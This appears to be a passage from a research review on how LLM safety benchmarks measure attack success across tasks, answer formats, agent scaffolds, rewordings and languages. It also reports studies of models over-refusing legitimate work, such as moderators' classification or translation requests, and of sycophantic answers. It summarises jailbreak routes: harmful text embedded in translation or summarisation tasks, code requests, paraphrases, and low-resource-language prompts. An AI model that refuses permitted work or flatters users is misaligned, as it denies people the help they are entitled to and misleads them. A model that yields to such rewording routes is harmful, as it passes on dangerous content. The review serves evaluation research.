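The table rules out the explanation that a single θ determined how models behave on all these prompts and the translation prompts were just harder to handle safely. As in the earlier example with two models, a different intercept or loading shared by all models can change the gaps between them but can't reverse their order.

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B swap order across tasks. GPT-4o-mini has the lower ASR on code (12% against 39.2%) and classification, but a far higher one on translation (91.8% against 29.4%). From code to translation, the log-odds of GPT-4o-mini complying rise by 4.4. The same rise would take Llama 3.1 8B from 39.2% to about 98%, but its ASR fell. Chance is unlikely to explain the swap, because the two models are about eight standard errors apart on translation and three on code. An average across the four tasks could therefore give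 either model the lower ASR, depending on the weight given to translation.

The type of harm, rather than the task, may explain the reversal. GPT-4o-mini may be strict about malware and lenient about abusive language in any task. The models would then differ on two dimensions of harm, and the tasks would look different only because one used malware and the other used abusive language.

Code and classification rank the six models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This agreement is surprising because malware requests and questions about stereotypes have little content in common. Translation correlates at only 0.43 with code and 0.49 with classification. Attack success in translation may depend on something that does not affect the other two tasks, although six models are too few to be confident of this.

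Large differences in the size of a gap are weaker evidence than a reversal. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites results for 13 coding models that refused nearly all requests to explain harmful things, such as how a keylogger works, but complied much more often with matching requests for working code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models, so the switch to code seems to affect some far more than others.

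But a uniform shift could produce the same range. Suppose that switching to code lowers the log-odds of a safe response by 4 for every model. A model that safely handles 99.9% of the text requests falls to 94.8% on code, a gap of about five points. A model that starts at 95% falls to 26%, a gap of 69 points. On a test with a few dozen prompts, the two starting rates would be hard to tell apart. When safe-response rates on one task are near 100%, an analyst can't tell from the gaps in percentage points whether changing the task affected the models differently.

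### The same harmful text in nine tasks

A better comparison uses the same harmful content for every model and task. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, did this with 1,357 harmful texts, nine tasks and nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. Each task, such as translating or explaining a text, was harmless in itself, and the harm came from the text the user supplied.

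Translation had the highest rate of harmful responses, averaging 51.2% across the nine models. Summarization came second at 40.0%, and writing posts on the text's topic had the lowest rate, at 7.1%. Every task used the same texts, so differences in subject or severity can't explain this range.

Chu and colleagues found a higher attack success rate for translation than for summarization, the opposite of what Fu and colleagues found in Llama 2. This may be because the two studies tested mostly different models, but they also used different judges. Fu and colleagues looked for standard refusal phrases, so any summary counted as compliance. Chu and colleagues ran each response through OpenAI's moderation filter, which rates the harmful content in the response. A summary can pass the filter by leaving out the worst parts of a text, while a faithful translation keeps them. Translation could therefore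 have the higher rate even if models were equally willing to do both tasks.

The filter agreed with human raters only about 80% of the time, and it may work differently on the Chinese translations than on the English summaries. The averages therefore reflect both how the models behave and how the filter handles each kind of output.

Individual models show a reversal that different content can't explain. These are the percentages of harmful responses for Gemini 3 Pro and for Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba:

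| Task | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 61.4 | 95.6 | 51.2 |
| Explanation | 39.9 | 77.2 | 35.2 |
| Extension | 33.2 | 43.3 | 26.8 |
| Style writing | 41.4 | 2.1 | 9.5 |

Qwen3 looks less safe on the first three tasks and much safer on style writing. Each figure is based on 1,357 texts and has a standard error below 1.5 points, so these differences are not noise. One θ per model, with the same curve for both models, cannot produce this reversal.

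Style writing relies mainly on a model's existing knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro's harmful responses on this task contained little of the user's text, scoring 1.8 for groundedness on a scale of 1 to 5. Its translations and explanations, like those of the other models, stayed close to the source. The style-writing score may therefore measure a model's tendency to generate new content on a harmful theme, while the translation score measures its tendency to reproduce harmful content it is given. The filter may also be more sensitive to Gemini's writing style than to Qwen's. Checking this would require rating a sample of both models' responses by hand.

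*DeflectBench* (2026) also holds content constant, asking models to produce fallacious arguments for the same 80 claims under seven framings. GPT-5.5 refused nearly every request with a political or manipulative framing and almost none with a coaching framing. Only two of the four models refused the political and manipulative framings, so the effect of framing again depended on the model. Refusal varied less across claims, with average rates per claim ranging from 19.3% to 30.3%.

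*DeflectBench* interprets this as a sign that models react to surface features of a request. But its framings change the purpose of the request, which can determine whether it is harmful. A debate coach has a good reason to ask for an example of a personal attack. A model that helps the coach but refuses someone who wants to use the attack to manipulate people may be handling both cases well.

### Tests in which refusing is a mistake

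Classification causes a further problem because the safe response is often to do the task. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) turned 1,442 harmful queries into several kinds of test. In one, a model answered the query directly. In another, it labeled a response to the query as safe or unsafe. There was also a multiple-choice version.

All 13 models failed between 0% and 2.7% of the time when they answered directly. They failed much more often on the safety judgments, with rates of 15.1% for GPT-4 Turbo, 43.0% for Llama 3 8B and 50.1% for ChatGLM3, which is no better than guessing. Mou and colleagues conclude that safety training generalizes poorly from one kind of task to another.

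The two failure rates count different mistakes, though. A model fails the direct test by producing something harmful, and the judgment test by mislabeling a response. Half of the responses were harmless, so a model can fail the judgment test by labeling a harmless response as harmful. In the multiple-choice version, refusing to choose also counted as a failure, and refusals made up 13.9 of the 31.6 percentage points that Llama 2 13B lost.

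A very cautious model can get a perfect score on the direct test even if it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but caution alone doesn't help it label responses correctly. The matched queries improve on the prompts in *Multitask Mayhem*, but they can't make the two scores measure the same thing. Direct failure rates are also so close to zero that they vary too little to show how closely the two abilities are related.

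Refusal is even more clearly a mistake in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which gave 16 open models three classification tasks. On average, the models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, 5.6% of requests to rate how polite it was and 1.4% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Most prompts also told the model to adopt a persona, such as a person of a particular race or religion, and these personas tended to raise the refusal rate.

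Content moderators routinely rate offensive text. Llama 2 13B refused to do this 87.4% of the time, and Qwen2.5 32B never refused. *Multitask Mayhem* counts any answer as a successful attack. Under that rule, Llama 2 would have an attack success rate of 12.6% and Qwen2.5 a rate of 100%, so Qwen2.5 would look completely unsafe even though it is more useful to a moderator.

### Refusals that depend on the task

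Researchers also disagree about translation. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, treat translation as a legitimate task even when the text is sensitive, and they count refusals as errors. One of their prompts asks for a French translation of a question about making chlorine gas at home. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18 of 49 such translation requests, an error rate of 36.7%. Under Jan and colleagues' rule, those 18 refusals would count as safe responses and the other 31 as successful attacks, giving an ASR of 63.3%.

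Maskey and colleagues compared 12 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B refused 27.7% of requests for sentiment analysis and 24.0% of requests for keywords, but only 1.6% of requests to label each word's part of speech. The sets of prompts differed in size, but refusal rates also varied among six tasks with 186 prompts each, from 0.5% for shuffling the words of a text to 9.1% for continuing a conversation.

The amount of harmful text in the output doesn't seem to determine these rates. Llama almost never refused to list a text's words with their parts of speech, which repeats the entire text, but it refused more than a quarter of the time to give a sentiment label, which repeats none of it. Fu and colleagues similarly found that the harmfulness of a task's output did not correlate strongly with how often Llama 2 refused the task.

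For each task, Maskey and colleagues then computed a direction associated with refusal by subtracting the model's average activations on answered prompts from its average activations on refused prompts. If refusal worked the same way in every task, these directions would be nearly identical.

Refusal directions from different tasks were fairly similar for requests that were harmful in themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction captured 79.7% of the set of directions for these requests, but only 46.9% for refusals of ordinary tasks with sensitive content. An intervention tailored to each task eliminated the refusals of ordinary tasks. An intervention on the general refusal direction removed only about half of them and disrupted refusals of harmful requests more.

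If this pattern is widespread, refusing to translate a text partly depends on something other than a general tendency to refuse, and translation items may load less strongly on a common θ than direct requests do. But the evidence comes mostly from Llama. The differences were much smaller for Qwen2.5 7B (78.9% and 74.6%) and Gemma 3 4B (73.5% and 67.3%). The harmful requests and the ordinary tasks also came from different datasets. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of refusal at the model's first layer, probably by relying on differences in wording.

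### Weaker safety, an easier test to fail or legitimate work

A high attack success rate (ASR) in translation or classification can mean that models are less safe in that task, that the test is easier to fail, or that the judge is penalizing legitimate work. These explanations lead to different predictions, and there is already some evidence on each.

To show that models are less safe as translators, a test would have to find that they refuse a direct question but translate a text containing the answer, and that the translation gives users dangerous information they did not already have. The clearest test would use text in a language the user can't read. Neither *Multitask Mayhem* nor the study by Chu and colleagues limited its translation prompts to such cases.

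Chu and colleagues asked six models to translate 94 hateful texts, then repeated the request with an instruction to check the text for safety first. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the rate for the other models was 5% or less in nearly every case. This suggests that models can often identify the harm in texts they translate but don't always act on it. However, the instruction also implies that the user wants harmful texts rejected, so a model that had considered the translation acceptable might refuse simply because it was following the instruction.

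Jan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on summarization, with and without 200 added examples of safe behavior in text generation. The examples lowered its attack success rate from 93.9% to 61.2% on translation and from 48.2% to 14.3% on classification. The log-odds of complying fell by 2.3 on translation and 1.7 on classification, so the examples helped translation at least as much, although Jan and colleagues take the high remaining rate as a sign that such examples don't protect translation well. We would expect these results if one tendency influenced both tasks and the translation prompts were harder to handle safely.

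Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent. When it was fine-tuned on translation, adding the safety examples left its ASR on translation at 98% but lowered its ASR on classification from 91% to 52.7%. A shared tendency to refuse therefore can't fully explain this model's results.

If the test is merely easier to fail in some tasks, the gap between tasks should shrink once their content is equally harmful. Human raters could check this by scoring how harmful the prompts are without knowing which task each belongs to. For the prompts in *Multitask Mayhem*, OpenAI's moderation filter is a rough substitute. When Jan and colleagues added it to GPT-4o-mini, the ASR on translation fell from 91.8% to 28.6%, equivalent to blocking 31 of 45 translations. On classification it fell only from 51.8% to 48.2%, or two of 29 answers. By this measure, most of the translation prompts contained obviously abusive text,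 while most of the classification prompts did not. But the filter blocked none of the malware code, so passing it doesn't show that a response is harmless.

If models are doing legitimate work, the apparent failures should mostly disappear when an expert judges whether the response gives the user anything harmful he didn't already have. Whether a model complies should also depend on the user's purpose. A model with good judgment would translate an abusive tweet for a moderator but refuse to translate it into five languages for a harassment campaign. A model with weak safety would translate it in both cases, and an overly cautious one in neither.

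There is no settled professional standard for where to draw this line. Chu and colleagues cite a code of ethics that requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on making weapons. OpenAI's Model Spec gave its models more freedom to transform text that a user supplies. This might help explain why GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses in 35.5% of Chu and colleagues' tests, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, the average number of tasks with a harmful response, out of nine, rose from 1.6 to 7.3 for violent texts but fell from 3.7 to 2.8 for sexual texts.

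Code probably gives the strongest evidence of weaker safety, because a request for ransomware supplies no text to transform and a working program is a new danger. Security researchers sometimes need such programs, but legitimate need justifies fewer of these requests than requests to translate harmful text. The classification results in *Multitask Mayhem* are probably the weakest evidence, since many of the prompts were mild forced choices and the judge counted any answer as a failure. Translation probably falls in between, because models do pass on harmful material when they translate, but nobody has measured how much of it a responsible translator would have refused.

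No published study appears to have run a multigroup factor analysis across summarization, translation, code and classification. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applies factor analysis to safety responses but compares languages rather than tasks. Stewart and colleagues tested HarmBench prompts for differential item functioning between developers. Chu and colleagues' design comes closest to what such an analysis needs because every text appears in every task, but nine models are too few to estimate loadings and thresholds for each task.

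## Multiple choice, open answers, rewording and agent scaffolds

When a test switches from direct questions to translation, the safe response may change too, so the gap in scores is hard to interpret. Changing only the response format seems less likely to cause this problem. A safety question has the same meaning with or without a list of possible answers, so one might expect a model's safe rate to stay about the same.

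Two early comparisons found that models did better on safety questions in free text than in multiple choice. *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) put the same questions to 14 models in both formats. Baichuan2-13B passed all of them in free text but only 45% in multiple choice. *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) turned 70 of its 11,435 multiple-choice questions into open ones. Six models again did better in free text, but their scores in the two formats correlated at 0.91, so the order of the models barely changed.

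### The same items with and without options

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared the formats on newer models. Five models from early 2026 answered 220 items, each in a multiple-choice and an open version. They did so once directly and once through a program that asked the whole question three times and combined the answers. The program made almost no difference, so these pass rates (in percent) combine both runs:

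| Items | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (70) | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (30) | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ, social bias (60) | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (10) | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (50) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The last two rows are not safety tests. On MMLU, all five models did better when given answer options, probably because recognizing a right answer is easier than recalling it. Part of the advantage came from faulty conversion, since three of the 50 questions still referred to options that the open version no longer had. Without those three, the advantage in the direct runs fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

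On the sycophancy items, which test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, answer options seem to have the opposite effect. In these items, a user describes himself and asks for the model's opinion on a subject where his own view is easy to guess. Gringras suggests, but did not test, that the effect arises because multiple choice gives the model an agreeable answer to pick, while in free text it has to compose one.

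On BBQ, every model scored 3 to 9 points higher in free text than in multiple choice. A shift shared by all models points to unequal intercepts, so scalar invariance fails and scores from the two formats are not comparable. It is impossible to tell whether the loadings are equal, because no model had more than three failures among its 120 free-text answers.

The shift on sycophancy was much less even. GPT-5.2 gained 2.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 32.9, so GPT-5.2 went from leading Opus by 15 points in multiple choice to trailing it by 15 in free text. A shared change of intercept or loading can't reverse the models' order, so the two formats may measure different tendencies, which would undermine even configural invariance. But the reversal may be due to the particular 70 items used. On 500 multiple-choice sycophancy items in the same study, Opus led in multiple choice too, by 49.0%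 to 42.5%.

### Different scoring for each format

A program scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter and comparing it with a key. A language model judged the free-text answers, using a separate rubric for each benchmark. The table therefore compares whole protocols, each with its own response format, passing rule and scorer.

Some BBQ questions include a passage that makes clear which of two people did something. A model that picks "can't be determined" fails these questions in multiple choice, but a judge looking for bias might pass the same reply in free text. On the 28 BBQ items of this kind, the pass rate was 91.1% in multiple choice and 99.3% in free text. In a small follow-up where models were told to choose a person, the judge passed some replies that expressed uncertainty or resisted the choice, but nobody has checked how much this contributes to the gap.

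Extracting the answer letter from a response can also introduce errors. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, and taking the last answer in its response instead of the first raised its BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, a faulty extraction rule counted the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I. This produced a 48-point gap between two products, which shrank to 15 points after Gringras fixed the rule. Errors of this size would be larger than most of the format effects.

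Gringras attributes the format gap to measurement rather than a change in the models' underlying safety. That is the cautious reading, but the data don't rule out a real change, since a model may be less sycophantic when it has to write its own answer. Human raters could help settle this by applying one rule to both the chosen options and the free-text answers. In the only audit so far of the free-text verdicts on bias, Opus, one of the models under test, checked 30 responses.

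### A scaffold that drops the answer options

The main part of the study tested scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and split or route its work. Gringras ran six models on four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 evaluations. BBQ, TruthfulQA and a sycophancy benchmark were multiple choice. The fourth benchmark combined XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmful requests with harmless ones that a model should answer.

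The ReAct scaffold lets a model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's draft. Each lowered the overall safe rate by 0.8 points from 75.9%, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The map-reduce scaffold lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or by 5.6 points when excluding Opus, which had also helped build the test software.

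In map-reduce, the model breaks the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer these without seeing the original, and a final call reads the original question and the workers' answers and picks an option. Gringras traced 150 of these runs. Half of the original questions contained answer options, but almost no workers received option markers: 0 of 150 first workers, 3 of 148 second workers and 5 of 125 third workers. So the workers were answering open questions, and the final call had to convert their answers back into a letter.

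To measure the effect of the missing answer options, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items. Across five models, 854 of 1,000 responses passed with direct prompting, 681 with map-reduce, and 784 with map-reduce and the options restored. The change recovered about 60% of the loss overall, 91% for Opus and none for Llama 4. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so restoring them may not explain the whole recovery.

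Free text raised scores on these two benchmarks in the format study, while losing the options lowered them under map-reduce. The results are compatible because the final map-reduce answer is still a letter that a program checks against a key. A worker can give a sensible open answer that leads the final call to the wrong option. Subtracting the format effect therefore does not correct a map-reduce score.

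The 7.3-point fall depends on the choice of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and 8.3 on BBQ, barely changed them on sycophancy, and raised them by 8.4 on the mix of harmful and harmless requests. TruthfulQA and BBQ supply 62% of the items, and if each benchmark had equal weight, the fall would be about 4.7 points. The 8.4-point gain doesn't necessarily mean the models became safer, because three quarters of those requests were harmless and a model could raise its score by refusing fewer requests of both kinds. Llama 4's refusal rate for the harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

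The multi-agent scaffold's small overall effect also combines larger effects in opposite directions. It raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points and lowered BBQ scores by 7.6. On BBQ questions that the passage answers, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while on ambiguous questions it rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic's instructions may have made the models more cautious without making them better at judging when to be cautious. In a further experiment, Gringras used chains of four calls that differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy stayed within four points of direct use in every model. With the most aggressive instructions, it fell below direct use in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. On questions with a clear answer, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4% in direct use to 31.6% with these instructions.

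### Opposite movements on the same sycophancy items

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but the scores of individual models changed much more. The table gives the percentage of non-sycophantic answers for the five models with usable data. The last column shows how often each model's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change | Views mentioned (%) |
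|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 | 58.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 | 25.8 |

A lower loading under map-reduce, which would be a failure of metric invariance, could make the best models' scores fall and the worst models' scores rise. The range between the best and worst models did shrink, from 38 points to 16. Score changes in opposite directions therefore don't by themselves show that the benchmark measures a different trait under this scaffold.

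However, a lower loading can't explain why Opus and GPT-5.2 reversed order. Opus led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points in direct use but trailed it by 13.6 under map-reduce, a deficit of more than four standard errors. Either the scaffold changed how sycophantic Opus was relative to GPT-5.2, or the items worked differently for the two models. Five models are too few for a factor analysis that could distinguish these explanations or test configural invariance.

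When Opus's sub-questions left out the user's views, 46.0% of its final answers were non-sycophantic, compared with 18.7% when they included them. For Llama 4, the figures were 35.8% and 12.4%. A worker that never sees the user's views can't tailor its answer to them, so these items no longer apply the same pressure to agree, although the final call still sees the full question. The pattern is only suggestive, because Gringras looked for it after seeing the results, and the items that prompt a mention of politics may be harder anyway. DeepSeek mentioned the user's views most often but lost only 4.2 points.

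Unreadable answers, which count as unsafe, also contributed to Opus's poor results. Leaving them out reduces its fall under map-reduce from 14.7 to 10.7 points across the three multiple-choice benchmarks.

### Generalizability theory and the coefficient of 0.251

With effects that vary this much by model and benchmark, it is natural to ask whether an average over all of them still says anything about a model. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, addresses this by splitting the variance of scores by source. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains that the analyst first chooses what the scores should tell apart and which conditions count as interchangeable. If the scores should tell models apart, and benchmarks and scaffolds are the conditions, the generalizability coefficient is

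G = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mb)/n_b + σ²(ms)/n_s + σ²(r)/(n_b n_s)]

Here σ²(m) is the variance of the models' true averages. The interaction terms σ²(mb) and σ²(ms) measure how much the gaps between models change across benchmarks and scaffolds, σ²(r) is the residual variance, and n_b and n_s are the numbers of benchmarks and scaffolds. G is 1 if the gaps between models are the same on every benchmark and scaffold, and 0 if the models' true averages are all equal. A benchmark that is harder by the same amount for every model does not lower G, because the gaps stay the same. A stricter coefficient, Φ, also counts such shifts in difficulty as error. In terms of invariance, unequal intercepts lower only Φ, while unequal loadings and changes in the models' order lower both Φ and G.

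The formula shows why repeating a test is often a poor way to make it more reliable. In Kishore's simulated example of language models grading written answers, repeated runs with the same prompt and grader agreed at 0.93, but G for a single grade was 0.74 when other prompts and graders counted as equally acceptable. Five runs raised G to 0.78, whereas four runs spread over two prompts and two graders raised it to 0.88. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives a similar limit for benchmarks with a single judge. If the judge favors some models over others, adding questions does not reduce that preference. On MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, G could not exceed about 0.80 with one current judge, however many questions the test had. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise treats prompts, judges and scoring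 methods as sources of error that evaluators usually leave hidden.

Gringras estimates G at 0.251 for the average over four benchmarks and four ways of running the models (direct use and three scaffolds). His figures imply that the models' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, compared with 4.5 points for the error. If these estimates are right, most of the difference between two models' overall scores would come from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds tested.

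However, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the overall score could be useless or quite good. The estimate is based on five models, which are too few to estimate well how much models vary in general. The interval is also rough, because it comes from drawing five models at random with repeats, and a typical draw contains only three or four different ones. Modest changes to the analysis also change the estimate a lot. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions.

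Gringras concludes that a single overall score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. This is reasonable, but the opposite movements of Opus and Llama 4 support it better than the coefficient does. G also depends on treating the four benchmarks as a sample from a larger set. A buyer who cares about only these four could count the differences between them as real information, which would make G higher.

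Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in verdicts, while the scaffold explains 0.5%. The benchmark's share mostly reflects that BBQ is easy to pass and the sycophancy test is hard. The scaffold's share is small partly because effects in opposite directions cancel, so scaffolds can still matter. On TruthfulQA, for example, map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's score by 37.8 points.

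### Rewording the same request

Rewording should be the mildest change of all, since the task, the response format and the harm can all stay the same. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 370 harmful requests in four ways: a paraphrase made by translating the request into a distant language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models received identical prompts, and Claude judged the responses.

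No version was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original, six were statistically significant, and in five of those the rewording lowered the attack success rate (ASR). The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose ASR rose from 7.6% to 13.5% in Chinese. But different requests got through in different wordings, so the share that succeeded in at least one was much higher than any average. The table gives both, in percent:

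| Model | Original wording | Average of five | Worst single wording | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

Zhou and colleagues argue that a model's exposure across all wordings, shown in the last column, matters more than its average. This is persuasive for deliberate misuse, because someone who fails with one wording can try another. The average better describes what happens when users ask only once. The choice of measure can change which model looks safer, since Gemini 2.5 Pro does better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on average but worse by exposure.

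Adding wordings can raise an exposure score but never lower it, so scores from benchmarks with different numbers of wordings would not be comparable. Random variation in the responses could also raise the score. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues gave two of the models each original request five times, at the setting that minimizes randomness. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in wording, but no verdict changed for either model.

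That check covers only the original English wording, so it would miss judging errors on the other versions. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses to each rewording, the four rewordings could add nearly four points to exposure. On a sample of 185 responses, the judge agreed well with a human rater, though somewhat less on Chinese (0.82) and mixed-language responses (0.81) than on English ones (0.92), where 1 is perfect agreement. Judge error could account for some of the smaller increases, but probably not for Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

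A rewording can also change what the request asks for, and Kishore considers a paraphrase that alters the construct to be a different test. The judge rated 92–94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions as keeping the harmful intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Counting only the versions that kept that intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's exposure slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%.

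Average scores would reveal little of this instability. Rewording makes some requests harder to handle safely and others easier, and these changes largely cancel out, so scalar invariance can look nearly intact for the whole benchmark while many individual items shift. Failures still overlap considerably across wordings. If they had been independent, exposure would have been 26–58%, well above the 12–28% that Zhou and colleagues observed.

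Rewording also affected responses to harmless requests. Models answered the original but refused at least one rewording for 6–18% of 250 harmless XSTest prompts, depending on the model.

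## Attack success rates across languages

Translating a prompt can change more than paraphrasing it does. The model or the judge may be less proficient in the new language. The translation may also slightly change what is being requested, or people in another country may consider the request less harmful. Each of these can raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR) without any change in the model's tendency to refuse.

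### The first multilingual tests

In 2023, several studies reported that safety training is less effective in low-resource languages, which have little text for models to learn from. According to *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful prompts into these languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards. Deng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with MultiJail, a set of unsafe English prompts that they translated into nine other languages, according to *XL-SafetyBench* (2026).

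*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on XSafety, which has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. All four were safest in English. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of the English prompts and 37.4% of the Bengali ones. For Vicuna, an open model, the rates were 6.0% and 81.6%. The order of the other languages varied between models. Google's PaLM-2, for example, did worst in Japanese (29.9%) and better in Bengali (21.9%).

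Wang and colleagues found that the average unsafe rate was about twice as high in Chinese (16.7%) as in English (8.0%), even though 13 of the 14 types of prompt came from a Chinese collection. They removed prompts specific to China and had professionals correct the machine translations. However, they used Google Translate to put the responses into English before ChatGPT judged them, so translation errors could change the verdict in every language except English.

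### Translated, adapted and native prompts

Later benchmarks produced less clear-cut results. Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues built M-ALERT by translating about 15,000 English prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish (*LLMs Lost in Translation*, 2024). They generated several machine translations of each prompt and kept the one with the highest automated quality score. Human raters gave a sample of the chosen translations an average score of 0.95 out of 1.

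Llama 3.1 8B was least safe in English, with a safe rate of 97.2%, compared with 98.8–99.4% in the other four languages. Most of this difference comes from the propaganda category, where its safe rate was 55.1% in English and 96.5% in German.

Friedrich and colleagues checked the translations and attribute such differences to the model, but their own example leaves some doubt. The English prompt asks for a fake news article about Donald Trump, and Llama wrote a joke about his love of burgers. The German version drops the word "news" and uses *gefälscht*, which is closer to "forged", and Llama refused. A German reader would be less likely to take this as a request for satire. A more lenient judge might also have rated the English joke safe.

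Similar averages can also hide differences on individual prompts. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had a safe rate of 97–98% in each of the five languages, but its responses received the same verdict in all five for only 89% of prompts. Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. The models' responses were partly random, so asking the same question twice in English would also produce some mismatches.

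Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) built *LinguaSafe*, a dataset of 45,000 items in 12 languages. It includes texts originally written in each language, plain translations, and "transcreated" prompts adapted to the local culture. In samples of prompts translated by a language model, the researchers found errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. After automated refinement, the error rates were 12% and 3%.

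English was the safest language for only four of the nine models that Ning and colleagues tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability score, where lower is safer, was 14.0 in English, 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian. Thai and Hungarian both count as medium-resource languages, so the amount of training data can't explain the gap. The low score in Thai partly reflects caution, because Claude was also oversensitive to harmless content in that language. Half of the vulnerability score comes from a multiple-choice test and half from free responses.

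Prompts written originally in each language make a benchmark more realistic, but they make its results harder to compare across languages. If the Hungarian prompts have no counterparts in Thai, a higher attack success rate in Hungarian may mean only that its prompts were harder to handle safely, and there are no shared prompts to use as anchors. Translated prompts do have counterparts, but they keep the original's assumptions about what is harmful. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks, found repeated reliance on translated English prompts.

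What counts as a safe response can also differ by country. Cannabis, one of M-ALERT's categories, is legal in only some places. *BabelSafe* (2026) argues that local rules and norms define safety, and takes its risk categories from 17 regional sources of AI regulation. *XL-SafetyBench* uses 25 harm subcategories specific to each country. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites evidence that harms that combine several elements often change meaning in translation. A benchmark built on local rules may measure safety better within each country, but when two countries' rules differ, there is no single standard for comparing a model's scores across them.

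### A model with separate terms for prompts, models and languages

A plain ASR can't separate these influences. Zhang, Patel, Truong and Koyejo of Stanford University tried to do so in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, published in May 2026. They used MultiJail's 315 prompts in ten languages and tested 61 model configurations, with ten responses per prompt. That makes about 1.9 million responses. Their item response theory (IRT) model extends the two-parameter model:

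P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α_i((θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL))])

Here i is the prompt, j is the model configuration and L is the language.

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| θ_j | The safety of model j |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe model j is in language L than in English |
| β_i | How hard prompt i is to handle safely in English |
| γ_L | How much harder language L makes all prompts |
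| τ_iL | How much harder language L makes prompt i in particular |
| α_i | How sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose a prompt has α = 2 and β = −0.5, and a model has θ = 1. The model has a 95% chance of responding safely in English. If δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.2 in Swahili, the chance falls to 88%. If the Swahili version of this prompt also has τ = 1, perhaps because the translator softened a key word, the chance falls to 50%. The gap τ is the prompt's differential item functioning (DIF) in Swahili.

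Zhang and colleagues set γ, δ and τ to zero in English, so θ, which they call language-agnostic, is the model's safety in English, and δ adjusts it for each other language.

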